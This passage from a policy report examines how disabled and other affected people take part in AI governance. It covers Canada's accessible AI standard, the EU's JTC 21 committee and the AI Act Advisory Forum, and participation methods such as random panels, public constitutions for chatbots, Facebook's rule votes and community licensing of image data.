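The Indian study is the most rigorous, but in some ways its setting is the least like AI governance. A council head spends public money on things that villagers can count within two years, whereas a standards committee writes text that companies decide how to follow, and the people who benefit may never learn that the committee existed. Women are also about half of any village, and so many of them needed water that almost any woman would probably have known about the need. A seat reserved for "people subject to AI" would represent no such shared need, although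 a seat for benefit claimants on a committee writing a standard for benefit systems might.

Health centres are a better guide to how a board works from day to day. Where paid staff prepare the options, board members mostly choose among them, and the same would probably happen in an AI body where technical staff or company experts write the drafts. The Mexican rulings are relevant to governments that adopt AI rules but do not cover private committees, although a legislature could require consultation before giving a committee's standard legal force.

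Standards organisations could find out more by running an experiment together. Suppose they have 60 new drafting groups between them. Before work starts, researchers ask affected people what each standard should contain and keep a dated list of the answers, much as Chattopadhyay and Duflo recorded villagers' requests. They then randomly assign the groups to three arrangements. Twenty groups receive the list as a written comment. Another twenty receive the list and reserve two seats for nominees of affected people's organisations, with expenses and support. The last twenty do the same, but also give the nominees the right to put items on the agenda and money for an independent technical adviser.

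When the standards are finished, readers who do not know which arrangement produced each standard check whether it met the most important request on its list. If 4 of 20 standards did so after written comments and 12 of 20 did so with seats, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 4 to 6 would be weak evidence, so the experiment could detect only a large effect. If seats did no better than comments but agenda rights and an adviser did, an organisation would know to pay for those, though it would take a fourth group of committees to separate the effects of the two.

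A requested change may be written into a standard and still help nobody. To find out, researchers would have to follow some of the products built to each standard and record how often those products failed the people the change was meant to help. They should also ask the engineers on each committee which changes made the standard worse, and test those complaints in the same way.

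## Canadian and European AI bodies measured against the rules

Disabled people have guaranteed places on the committee that wrote CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal agency, released on 3 December 2025. There was no second committee without them for comparison, so the effect of their participation on the standard is unknown. In Europe, disabled people have no guaranteed places on the committee that writes standards for the AI Act or on the forum that advises the European Commission about the Act.

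### Who wrote the Canadian standard

Accessibility Standards Canada has shortened the slogan to "nothing without us". At least 30% of the experts on each of its technical committees are disabled people, and 30% come from "equity seeking groups", which include women, Indigenous peoples, visible minorities, and sexual and gender minorities. The agency pays disabled people for taking part and makes the adjustments they need. Anyone can comment on a draft, in several accessible formats, before the committee finishes it. Disabled people also hold most of the seats on the agency's board.

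Accessibility Standards Canada's press release, *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, describes the committee as made up "primarily" of disabled people and members of equity-deserving groups. The two 30% minimums guarantee this only if nobody can count towards both. On a committee of 17, each minimum requires six people, so together they would require 12, a clear majority. If one person can count towards both, six disabled women would be enough and the other 11 members could be anyone. The agency does not explain which way it counts.

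Even a committee of the second kind could consist mostly of people without disabilities. If six of its 17 members were disabled men and six were non-disabled women, the word "primarily" would be accurate, but 11 members would not be disabled.

The published list of members gives their jobs and employers, which do not reveal who is disabled. A manager at a software company may be, and an employee of a disability organisation may not be. The list does show which kinds of organisation the members came from:

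| Main affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 6 |
| Companies and consultancies | 4 |
| Government departments and regulators | 3 |
| Federations of disability organisations | 2 |
| A charity that provides technology and services to disabled people | 1 |
| An AI ethics organisation | 1 |

The two members from federations were Kave Noori of the European Disability Forum and Mia Ahlgren of the Swedish Disability Rights Federation. No member came from a Canadian federation of disabled people or from a self-advocacy group, although Canada has a national self-advocacy group, People First of Canada. The chair, Jutta Treviranus, was on the committee as a professor.

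The committee's official categories are supposed to show that it is balanced, but nobody could judge its balance from them. The agency lists Noori and Ahlgren under government bodies, and an adviser from Statistics Canada under business and industry. Of the three people in the consumer and public interest category, one works for a regulator and another for a provincial government. These may be clerical errors.

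One of the background studies in the bibliography, by the Toronto service provider Surrey Place, examined how usable people with intellectual disabilities find digital information. Their experience therefore reached the committee through a service provider's research, the kind of route self-advocates set out to replace. The Canadian Association of the Deaf, by contrast, carried out its own research for the agency.

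### What a bank would have to do

The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. For example, a Canadian bank could follow it when buying an AI system to screen loan applications.

The bank must first announce its plan publicly, in accessible formats, and notify national disability organisations (clause 12.3). It must do this even if it thinks the system has nothing to do with disability, which is the claim the burden-of-proof test was designed to catch. It must then assess the system's likely effects with disabled people as "active participants in the decisions" (clause 12.2.2). Before it signs a contract, it must pay disabled people or disability organisations to test the system and help assess its impact, and have neutral experts verify that the system meets the criteria (clause 12.6).

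Once the system is running, applicants can ask for a decision made without AI or one that a person has checked, and neither may be slower or less thorough than the automated decision (clause 11.4). The bank must tell applicants how to contest a decision. It must also keep a public registry of harms and complaints, and work out with national disability organisations how much risk is unacceptable (clause 12.8). If the system no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, the bank must stop using it until it is fixed (clause 12.13).

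The committee responded to statistical discrimination by giving disabled people the choice of a human decision. Clause 11.2.6 bars organisations from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and an equivalent alternative. The committee applied the same principle to sign language, where a deaf person must be able to refuse an AI interpreter and get a human one "without any penalty".

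These are strong requirements, but two parts of the text weaken them. Most of the clauses on testing and feedback refer to "people with disabilities or disability organizations" and give no preference to organisations that disabled people control. The bank could pay a charity that runs group homes to test its loan system and still comply. The committee dropped the distinction that the CRPD Committee had carefully drawn between organisations *of* disabled people and organisations *for* them.

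The text is also inconsistent about disabled people's power within organisations. Clause 12 opens with a requirement that every process "shall" include disabled people in governance and decision-making. But Clause 12.1 uses "should", which marks only a recommendation, for their continuous involvement, including membership of boards and steering committees, so a bank with no disabled directors could probably argue that it complies.

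### Why the committee preferred process to tests

The committee wrote the AI standard mostly about processes and intended outcomes rather than precise, testable specifications, such as a minimum accuracy for disabled users. It accepted that such specifications are usually the best way to support compliance, but decided against them here because disabled people's needs vary so much and AI changes too quickly. It left technical details to later parts of the standard.

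The first reason is persuasive because the bank could meet an overall minimum while failing nearly everyone who communicates through a speech device. A duty to ask these people what goes wrong is more likely to reveal the problem.

A process is easier to fake, though, because two banks could hold the same meetings with the same testers and file the same reports while only one of them changes anything. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee in early 2025, acknowledged that standards' usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". The Canadian committee's best protection against this is the public registry, because outsiders could compare the complaints in it with what the bank did next.

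The standard is voluntary, and the agency has no power to enforce it. The agency can recommend it to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, which could lead to binding rules for federally regulated organisations such as banks and airlines. Until then, the registries would also be the simplest way to tell who uses the standard, because it requires organisations to publish them.

### Europe's committee for AI standards

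The European committee has far more legal power but gives affected people much less room to participate. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. At the Commission's request, JTC 21 is writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and education. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law once the Commission publishes references to them in the Official Journal.

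For the first time, companies will be able to use harmonised standards to show that a product respects fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters like whether a toy catches fire. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) warned that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Its *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, reports that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9%, from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees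 among the 143.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical work that needs industry's knowledge. It added that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, with more from civil society than in other areas of product safety.

The higher total makes the count less certain. If there were 200 experts, the search missed 57. Companies and consultancies would have had 39% of the places if none of the missing experts worked for them, and 68% if all of them did. Consultants were probably more likely than civil servants to mention the committee online, because they look for clients on LinkedIn and civil servants generally do not. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely to mention it than others.

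A later survey seems to contradict the count. The committee's inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only members and some officials can open, so the public cannot check how many people answered or who called themselves independent.

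The two findings may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. In the January count, companies alone had 54 of 143 places, or 38%. If most of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, the same committee would have had a business majority in the January count and a non-business majority in the March one. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them, so outsiders cannot tell which description is fairer.

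### Why a place at the table is not a vote

National delegations, not experts, vote on the finished drafts, so the share of experts matters less than it appears to. A committee in each country decides its delegation's position. In the few countries that publish their membership lists, these committees have even fewer civil society members than JTC 21 seemed to have. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4% of the French committee and 2 of the 89 members of the British one. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

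A company with offices in ten countries can join ten national committees. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same point, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they had the same line manager. The European Disability Forum has member organisations across the EU that could in theory do the same. But each would have to pay its national body's fees and find somebody with the time to take part, and disabled people's organisations that rely on volunteers can rarely do either.

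Experts also face practical obstacles, and usually pay for their own travel and hotels. Someone from a non-profit told the campaign group that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called attending meetings and collecting her members' views "a full-time job". An officer on one national committee estimated that perhaps twenty people followed the work closely and that at most five wrote the text.

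These people were professionals. A self-advocate would also need someone to turn drafts into Easy Read and go through them with her, and the confidentiality rules would make this harder. Participants should not share CEN and CENELEC's working documents outside the bodies cooperating in the work, and they may not reveal who else attended or whom those people represented. A delegate who cannot show her own group the draft or tell them who opposed her will find it hard to take instructions from them.

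Big companies may also have shaped the starting point for the European committee, JTC 21. International standards bodies had already written AI standards that defined "risk" as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits. An expert who sits on both the international and European committees said nobody had challenged the definition internationally until it came up in JTC 21. The Commission later ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard on AI management, did not fit the AI Act.

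This episode counts in favour of experts and officials, since they caught the problem. It also shows how much a committee can decide by defining a term. If someone had asked a benefit claimant whose risk the standard was about, she would have understood at once why it mattered.

### The help on offer

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in European standardisation, though not to vote. They represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. No organisation has this status for disabled people.

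The EU also pays these four organisations. On the European Commission's figures, their average annual grants, for all standards and not only AI, are:

| Organisation | Represents | Average annual grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

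The Commission gives the four organisations about €4.2 million in all, nearly 40% of which goes to SBS. It also pays for individual experts who need help to attend, and for projects to recruit outsiders from universities, small companies and civil society. It reports that the four organisations' funding has grown and mostly covers the costs of their work, but concedes that they still struggle with how long the process takes and how the standards bodies are run.

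Some of these organisations have real influence. SBS chairs the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so it has some control over the agenda, which mattered a great deal in Indian villages. But SBS represents small companies, many of which sell AI. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, founded in January 2023, with ANEC as co-chair. The group publishes ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman.

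Other civil society organisations take part without guaranteed status. The Commission named three as examples, which work on children's rights, equality and algorithm audits. None of the three is a disabled people's organisation, though such organisations may also be involved.

The European Commission also wants a different kind of standard from Canada's. It will assess the drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that concern the product rather than the company's skills or resources. Much of the Canadian text would probably fail because it specifies whom organisations should involve. The European standard on quality management may be an exception to the product rule, because it deals with how a company runs itself. Under most of the other European standards, affected people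 can expect little say once the text is finished, so taking part in the drafting matters more.

Delays have made that harder. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 alone held up work on quality management for more than a year, and the Commission pressed CEN and CENELEC to speed up. In October 2025 they gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee. They also allowed a standard to skip the usual final vote if it did well enough in the public enquiry, when anyone can comment on a complete draft.

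Companies needed the standards, which was a good reason to hurry. But an organisation with one part-time expert is less likely to be represented in a small group than in a large one. By the time it can comment on a complete draft, the definitions and structure are hard to change.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. Committee members' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes would become public, and the Commission would do more to balance the interests represented. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

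The complaint relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, partly because the Commission closely monitors how standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that there is an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it, so the second judgment did not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. To monitor the work, seven Commission officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. In February 2025, a dozen officials had reviewed every draft standard and found problems with many aspects, including how detailed the technical requirements were.

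The Commission may be right about the law. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho observed that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to participants' names and meeting minutes. But the Commission's position gives people a right to read a standard only when it is too late to change it. And because nobody buys a list of members, the commercial argument is much weaker for the list than for a draft.

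Another reason the Commission gave for rejecting the expert-group rules was that they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI. This is a sound objection to barring people with conflicts, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret. The Commission's own Advisory Forum on the AI Act has company members, and the Commission lists them in a public register.

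It was unclear whether the Commission itself knew where the committee's members worked. It told the Ombudsman that the members' list on the online platform showed which national body had appointed each expert but not the expert's workplace, and that it held no official statistics on the subject. The officials responsible for monitoring the committee therefore relied on the same unpublished questionnaire as everyone else.

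Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she reasoned that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still stressed the importance of transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

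This decision clears the Commission of failing in its duties but does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. Anjinho has no authority over the private bodies that run the committee, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission. A disabled people's organisation cannot formally object to a standard once the Commission has approved it, so it would have to persuade the European Parliament or a national government to object, as organisations in Mexico had to persuade the human rights commissions to act.

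### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act created an Advisory Forum and a Scientific Panel of independent experts. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a member on the Forum, describes it in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) as the only formal body in which civil society has a mandated role in advising on the Act.

The Commission chose 174 members of the Forum from more than 700 applicants and announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. The total is 179 because five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC, which run JTC 21, have guaranteed places, but no organisation of disabled people does.

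The Act calls for a balance between industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. ECNL counted 36 of the 174 members (about 21%) as registered non-profits, and concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups concerned with rights and the public interest. The number of rights groups could be lower than 36, because trade associations are often non-profits too.

The Commission lists the 36 members in its Register of Commission Expert Groups. That total does not show how many members come from organisations that disabled people control, or how many come from self-advocacy groups, which are the useful figures for disabled people.

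Disability organisations wanted the Forum to start work sooner. Applications closed in September 2025, and nothing visible happened for nine months. In April 2026 more than 35 organisations and researchers protested in a letter coordinated by ECNL and reproduced in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The signatories included the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People, an association of autistic people's groups. The Forum did not yet exist to advise the Commission as it worked on guidelines for high-risk systems, or EU lawmakers as they negotiated changes to the AI Act.

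Its influence will depend partly on its rules of procedure, which the members write and vote on themselves. By early July they had neither settled these rules nor elected co-chairs. If every member votes, 88 of the 174 make a majority, so the non-profits would need 52 allies to pass a rule that protected them. The members can give opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents national governments, so the bodies they advise largely choose the questions.

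The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The first meeting took place online on 19 June. If 179 members shared a three-hour meeting equally, each would speak for about one minute. The useful work will therefore have to happen in subgroups. To judge whether affected people have a say, one would need to look at who joins those subgroups and who writes their drafts.

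Nobody is required to follow the Forum's advice. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* argues that large companies can still dominate standard-setting because participation through the Forum is not binding. The Forum has only indirect influence on JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards. The Forum can advise the Commission about them, and the Commission can refuse to approve a bad one.

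### The three bodies and the eight tests

The tests come from rules about disabled people, but JTC 21 and the Forum deal with AI that affects almost everyone, so for those two bodies "the group" in the table means affected people in general, including disabled people. The Canadian column covers how the agency made its standard, not what the standard requires of other organisations. "Unknown" means the evidence above does not settle the point. Checking the Forum's register entry, rules of procedure or expenses policy would easily settle several of these points.

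| Test | Canadian committee | JTC 21 | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control | Weak: two of 17 members came from disability federations, and none from a self-advocacy group | Partly: unions answer to their members, but most affected people have no such organisation there | Unknown |
| 2. Timing | Yes: disabled people helped to write the draft, and the public could comment before the committee finished it | Partly: organisations can join early if they can afford to, and everyone else sees a complete draft | No for the first half of 2026, unknown since |
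| 3. Burden of proof | Not relevant: the whole standard is about disabled people | No sign of such a rule | No sign of such a rule, and the Forum advises on request |
| 4. Priority and reasons | Unknown: the committee worked by consensus | No priority; unknown whether people who comment get reasons | Unknown |
| 5. Support | Yes: pay, adjustments and accessible formats | Partly: grants for some, but many experts pay their own travel | Unknown |
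| 6. Seats | No: the agency selected the members | Partly: organisations send their own experts, but the four with guaranteed access have no vote | No: the Commission selected the members |
| 7. Funding | Unknown: the agency pays members and funds research, which may not cover an organisation's running costs | Partly: lasting grants for four organisations, none of them for disabled people | Unknown |
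| 8. Remedy | Unknown | Weak: the Commission can reject a standard, and Parliament or governments can object, but affected people cannot | Weak: the Ombudsman can investigate the Commission but cannot overturn its decisions |

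## Random selection, mass votes and community control of data

Most of the eight tests depend on affected people having an organisation that can nominate a committee member, receive money and go to court. Most chatbot users have no such organisation, and building one takes years. A company or public body can still ask people directly, by selecting some at random or letting all of them vote. A group that has an organisation can sometimes do without a committee seat if it controls something AI developers need, such as photographs of its members.

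### Drawing names at random

Random selection works much like choosing a jury. An organiser decides which population to draw from, invites people at random, and usually adjusts the panel to match that population on traits such as age, sex and income. The members read briefing papers, question experts and give advice. They have no obligations to voters or donors, and a company cannot fill the panel with its own staff.

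The drawback of random selection is that it can easily leave out a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the public, each draw has a 98% chance of missing it, so a panel of n people has a 0.98ⁿ chance of including no members of the group.

| People on the panel | Chance of nobody from the group | Average number from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 71% | 0.3 |
| 52 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 174 | 3% | 3.5 |
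| 202 | 2% | 4.0 |

A randomly selected panel needs 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 2% of the public. For comparison, the committee behind Canada's AI standard had 17 members, and the European Commission appointed 174 to its Advisory Forum. Mansbridge thought one representative was rarely enough, and a random panel of 174 still has about a one in three chance of including fewer than three members of the group. Matching the panel's makeup to the public's does not solve this, because the group's proportional share of 17 seats is about a third of a seat.

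### Anthropic's public constitution

The AI company Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. A model picks which of two answers to a request better fits a principle, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried letting the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

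A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, starting with 21 examples from the researchers, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, which left 275 statements. They then took the most widely supported ones until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, and reworded them as 75 principles.

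To measure support, software sorted the voters into two camps by how they had voted. A statement's score was roughly the share who agreed in one camp multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. If 90% of both camps agreed, the statement scored 0.81 and passed the cut-off of about 0.72. If 95% of one camp and half of the other agreed, it scored 0.48 and failed.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a little unfair, because the formula lets the smaller camp block a statement, but it is right about groups too small to form a camp. Suppose 20 disabled participants all belong to a camp of 400 and all reject a statement that 90% of everyone else supports. Agreement in their camp falls from 90% to 85.5%, the score falls from 0.81 to 0.77, and the statement still passes.

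The process nevertheless produced a principle about disability. The researchers based it on three statements from participants asking for AI to understand disabled people and be accessible to them, and Anthropic's own constitution had no close equivalent. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability, and the team thinks the new principle may explain this. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics.

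The accessibility principle required little of other users. The final list does not include one of the researchers' examples, that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Majorities will often accept changes that require nothing of them, but they are less likely to agree to put another group's needs before their own.

The team did not break the results down by demographic group, so nobody knows how disabled participants voted. It wanted to protect privacy and avoid claiming that anyone "spoke for" a particular group. The team also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trial runs without this filter drew more junk answers. The filter would have excluded a benefit claimant who is scored by an algorithm but never discusses generative AI.

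### Surveys and deliberation since 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more recent exercise, for which the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, aiming for variety. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

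The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant, and it lists this as a limitation.

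If 2% of participants agreed with the Model Spec on only 30% of rankings and everyone else agreed on 81%, average agreement would still be 80%. Participants also had to read English, and anyone who needed Easy Read would have struggled with the task.

Surveys like this record people's first reactions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* instead used Deliberative Polling in October 2025. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. A control group answers the survey without deliberating, so researchers can tell whether the discussion or something in the news changed people's minds.

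The Stanford lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions about people, including in work, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively.

Fewer than 2% of Americans live in Colorado, so a random national sample of 202 would have included only three or four Coloradans. The lab avoided this by recruiting a separate Colorado sample. An organiser could do the same for deaf patients or rejected job applicants if somebody had a list of them. Otherwise, a group making up 2% of the population would get about four of the 202 places, and if the participants talked in groups of ten, at least 16 of the 20 groups would include none of them.

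Companies have used the same method. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports on 503 people in India and the United States who discussed agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. Meta ran the forum with the Stanford lab and companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Participants were wary of letting agents handle complex medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to give final approval. They would also rather tell an agent about their culture than have it guess from their location or language.

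These answers are sensible, but the companies chose the questions. The forum's questions covered how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them, so it was not designed to find out what happens to people affected by someone else's agent, such as a tenant whose landlord has an agent deal with repairs.

Random panels work best on questions where most people have a similar stake and no group has special knowledge, such as how much risk to accept from a general-purpose model. They also give unorganised users some say within months. But the panels disband afterwards, so no member is responsible for noticing if a company adopts their advice and quietly drops it a year later.

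### Facebook's votes on its own rules

A mass vote avoids the sampling problem by inviting everyone. In 2009, Facebook introduced votes on its terms of use and privacy policy. A proposed change went to a vote of all users if it attracted more than 7,000 comments (Reason, 2012). The result was binding only if more than 30% of active registered users took part. Otherwise, Facebook treated it as advice.

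| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | About 640,000 | 0.32% | 60 million | About 75% for the new rules, which Facebook adopted |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | About 250 million | 87% for the old rules, which Facebook replaced anyway |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 300 million | 88% for the old rules, which Facebook could again replace |

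In 2009 Facebook waived its 30% turnout threshold and counted the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It also promised to lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. But the threshold was still 30% in June 2012, when users rejected new rules and Facebook adopted them anyway, saying the result was only advisory (statement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*).

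In December 2012, Facebook users voted on rule changes that included abolishing such votes. Schrage (2012), writing for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 589,141 people voted to keep the existing rules. He added that turnout was below 1%, even though Facebook had publicised the vote by email and in users' news feeds.

Facebook could hardly have reached the threshold of 300 million votes whatever it did. The US presidential election a month earlier had drawn about 129 million. Facebook's vote lasted seven days, so users would have had to cast an average of about 500 votes a second. The threshold also rose as the company grew, by 240 million votes between 2009 and December 2012, while the number of people who voted barely changed.

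Users had little reason to vote. They had to compare two sets of long legal documents, knowing that one vote among hundreds of millions would almost certainly make no difference. A turnout threshold also gives supporters of a change a reason not to vote. The 79,731 people who voted for the new rules in December 2012 brought the vote slightly closer to binding Facebook to the old ones. Researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre" before it finished, and the later votes support that description.

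If the threshold had been low enough to make the June 2012 vote binding, about one user in 3,000 would have decided the rules for everyone. Those voters may have been right about privacy, but nobody could tell whether other users agreed. Polling a random sample of 1,000 users would have measured how many did, to within about three percentage points.

Even with full turnout, 2% of users voting as a bloc would change the result only if neither side had more than about 51% of the other users' votes. People who are subject to AI but are not customers have no vote. Votes work better inside an organisation with a few thousand members, who may know the candidates and can vote out a board that ignores them.

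### Three organisations and 1,200 photographs

AI image generators often depict disabled people as sad, lonely or inactive, and get their equipment wrong. For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) paid three disability organisations to tell developers what a good picture would look like. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and people from all three organisations co-wrote the paper.

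Each organisation appointed a project lead, who worked three days a week for three months. The lead chose about ten pictures that represented the community well, grouped the ideas behind them into themes, and consulted members. The lead then collected 400 photographs, explained why each was a good picture, and marked the people and objects that mattered in it. Finally, each lead rated about 300 AI-generated images.

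They noticed things an ordinary reviewer would probably have missed. One AI image showed a teacher of short stature standing on a stool to reach a blackboard. The Kenyan lead who rated it pointed out that the teacher could easily fall off, because the stools people actually use have a second step.

| | Blind and partially sighted learners, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | People with dwarfism, United States |
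|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 3,000 learners | Over 600 members | Over 7,500 members |
| People consulted | 16, at a one-day workshop | 57, in interviews and group meetings | 18 board members and committee chairs |
| Groups missing | Rural members, younger children and students | Elderly members | LGBTQ members, among others |
| Effect on the themes | High | Medium | Low |

The three project leads had the final say over the photographs, and two of them belonged to the disability community they represented. Consultation reached almost a tenth of the Kenyan short stature group but less than 1% of the other two groups. It made the least difference in the American organisation, which consulted only its own leaders. That organisation also has many average-height relatives among its members, and the organisation for blind learners counts sighted teachers as part of its community, so someone would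 have to check whether either passed the control test.

The organisations could still go and look for the people who were missing, which a random panel cannot do. At the Nairobi workshop, blind professionals worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The project lead did not want to impose their view on rural members. He had assumed that blind people did not farm, but on visits to the countryside he met many who did, and he added farming as a theme.

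### The licences and their enforcement

Choksi, Huda and colleagues then helped the same three leads write the terms on which others could use the photographs (*Terms of Care*, 2026). A researcher taught them the basics of copyright in a 90-minute online class. Each lead later spent an hour using a worksheet to choose a standard licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes free copyright licences, and add terms about credit, permitted uses, banned uses and values.

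They could choose a licence that gives up all control or one called CC BY-SA, which requires users to credit the source and to share any adapted version on the same terms. All three chose CC BY-SA, mainly because it seemed to leave their communities with more ownership. Their additions differed a good deal:

- The Kenyan organisation for blind learners allowed AI training and work on accessibility. It banned modifying the photographs, as well as defamation, pornography and surveillance. Its lead was especially worried about pictures of children turning into jokes on social media.
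- The Kenyan short stature organisation allowed most uses, including media, education and AI development. It banned facial recognition, military and police uses, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify people.
- The American dwarfism organisation banned use by the media, by for-profit organisations, and anywhere in the pharmaceutical or entertainment industries. It has long refused to help market treatments that would make people with dwarfism taller, and it does not want its members' pictures to promote wrestling or circus acts.

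These terms express each community's concerns far better than a standard licence would, but some of them contradict the licence they are added to. CC BY-SA lets anyone modify a work and use it commercially, so a company could argue that the standard text permits what the added terms forbid. Creative Commons also does not allow people to use its name for an altered licence. A lawyer could fix this by writing a separate licence.

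The American ban creates a harder problem because for-profit companies make most of the leading image generators. If they respected the licence, the photographs could not improve how those generators depict people with dwarfism. The organisation may prefer that, or may want companies to ask for permission, but either way it gives up some influence over the generated images to keep control of the data.

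The leads doubted that anyone would enforce the terms. The lead for the blind learners' organisation asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would comply. He also asked who would watch for violations, his organisation or Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The American lead asked much the same question, and all three organisations were unsure how the terms would work under other countries' laws.

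The researchers could offer little reassurance except that developers who use such sites are familiar with licences. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence doesn't provide monitoring or money for lawyers, and that some people will ignore it. They suggest that the sites should record who uses the data and give communities a way to have it taken down. Where copyright law allows AI training without permission, a developer may not need the licence at all.

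The organisations also had less control than the licences suggest. Their paid contract called for the finished photographs to be published openly, so they mostly chose the terms of release, not whether to release. Once other people have copies, the organisations cannot take them back. An organisation would have more control if it kept the photographs on its own system and let developers in one at a time, although a small charity would need technical staff to run such a system.

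Community control of data works best for a group that has an organisation and holds data developers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as recordings of fluent deaf signers. It does little for benefit claimants, because the benefits agency already has their records. Chatbot users also cannot bargain over conversations that a company already stores.

### Matching methods to groups

| Group | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
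|---|---|---|
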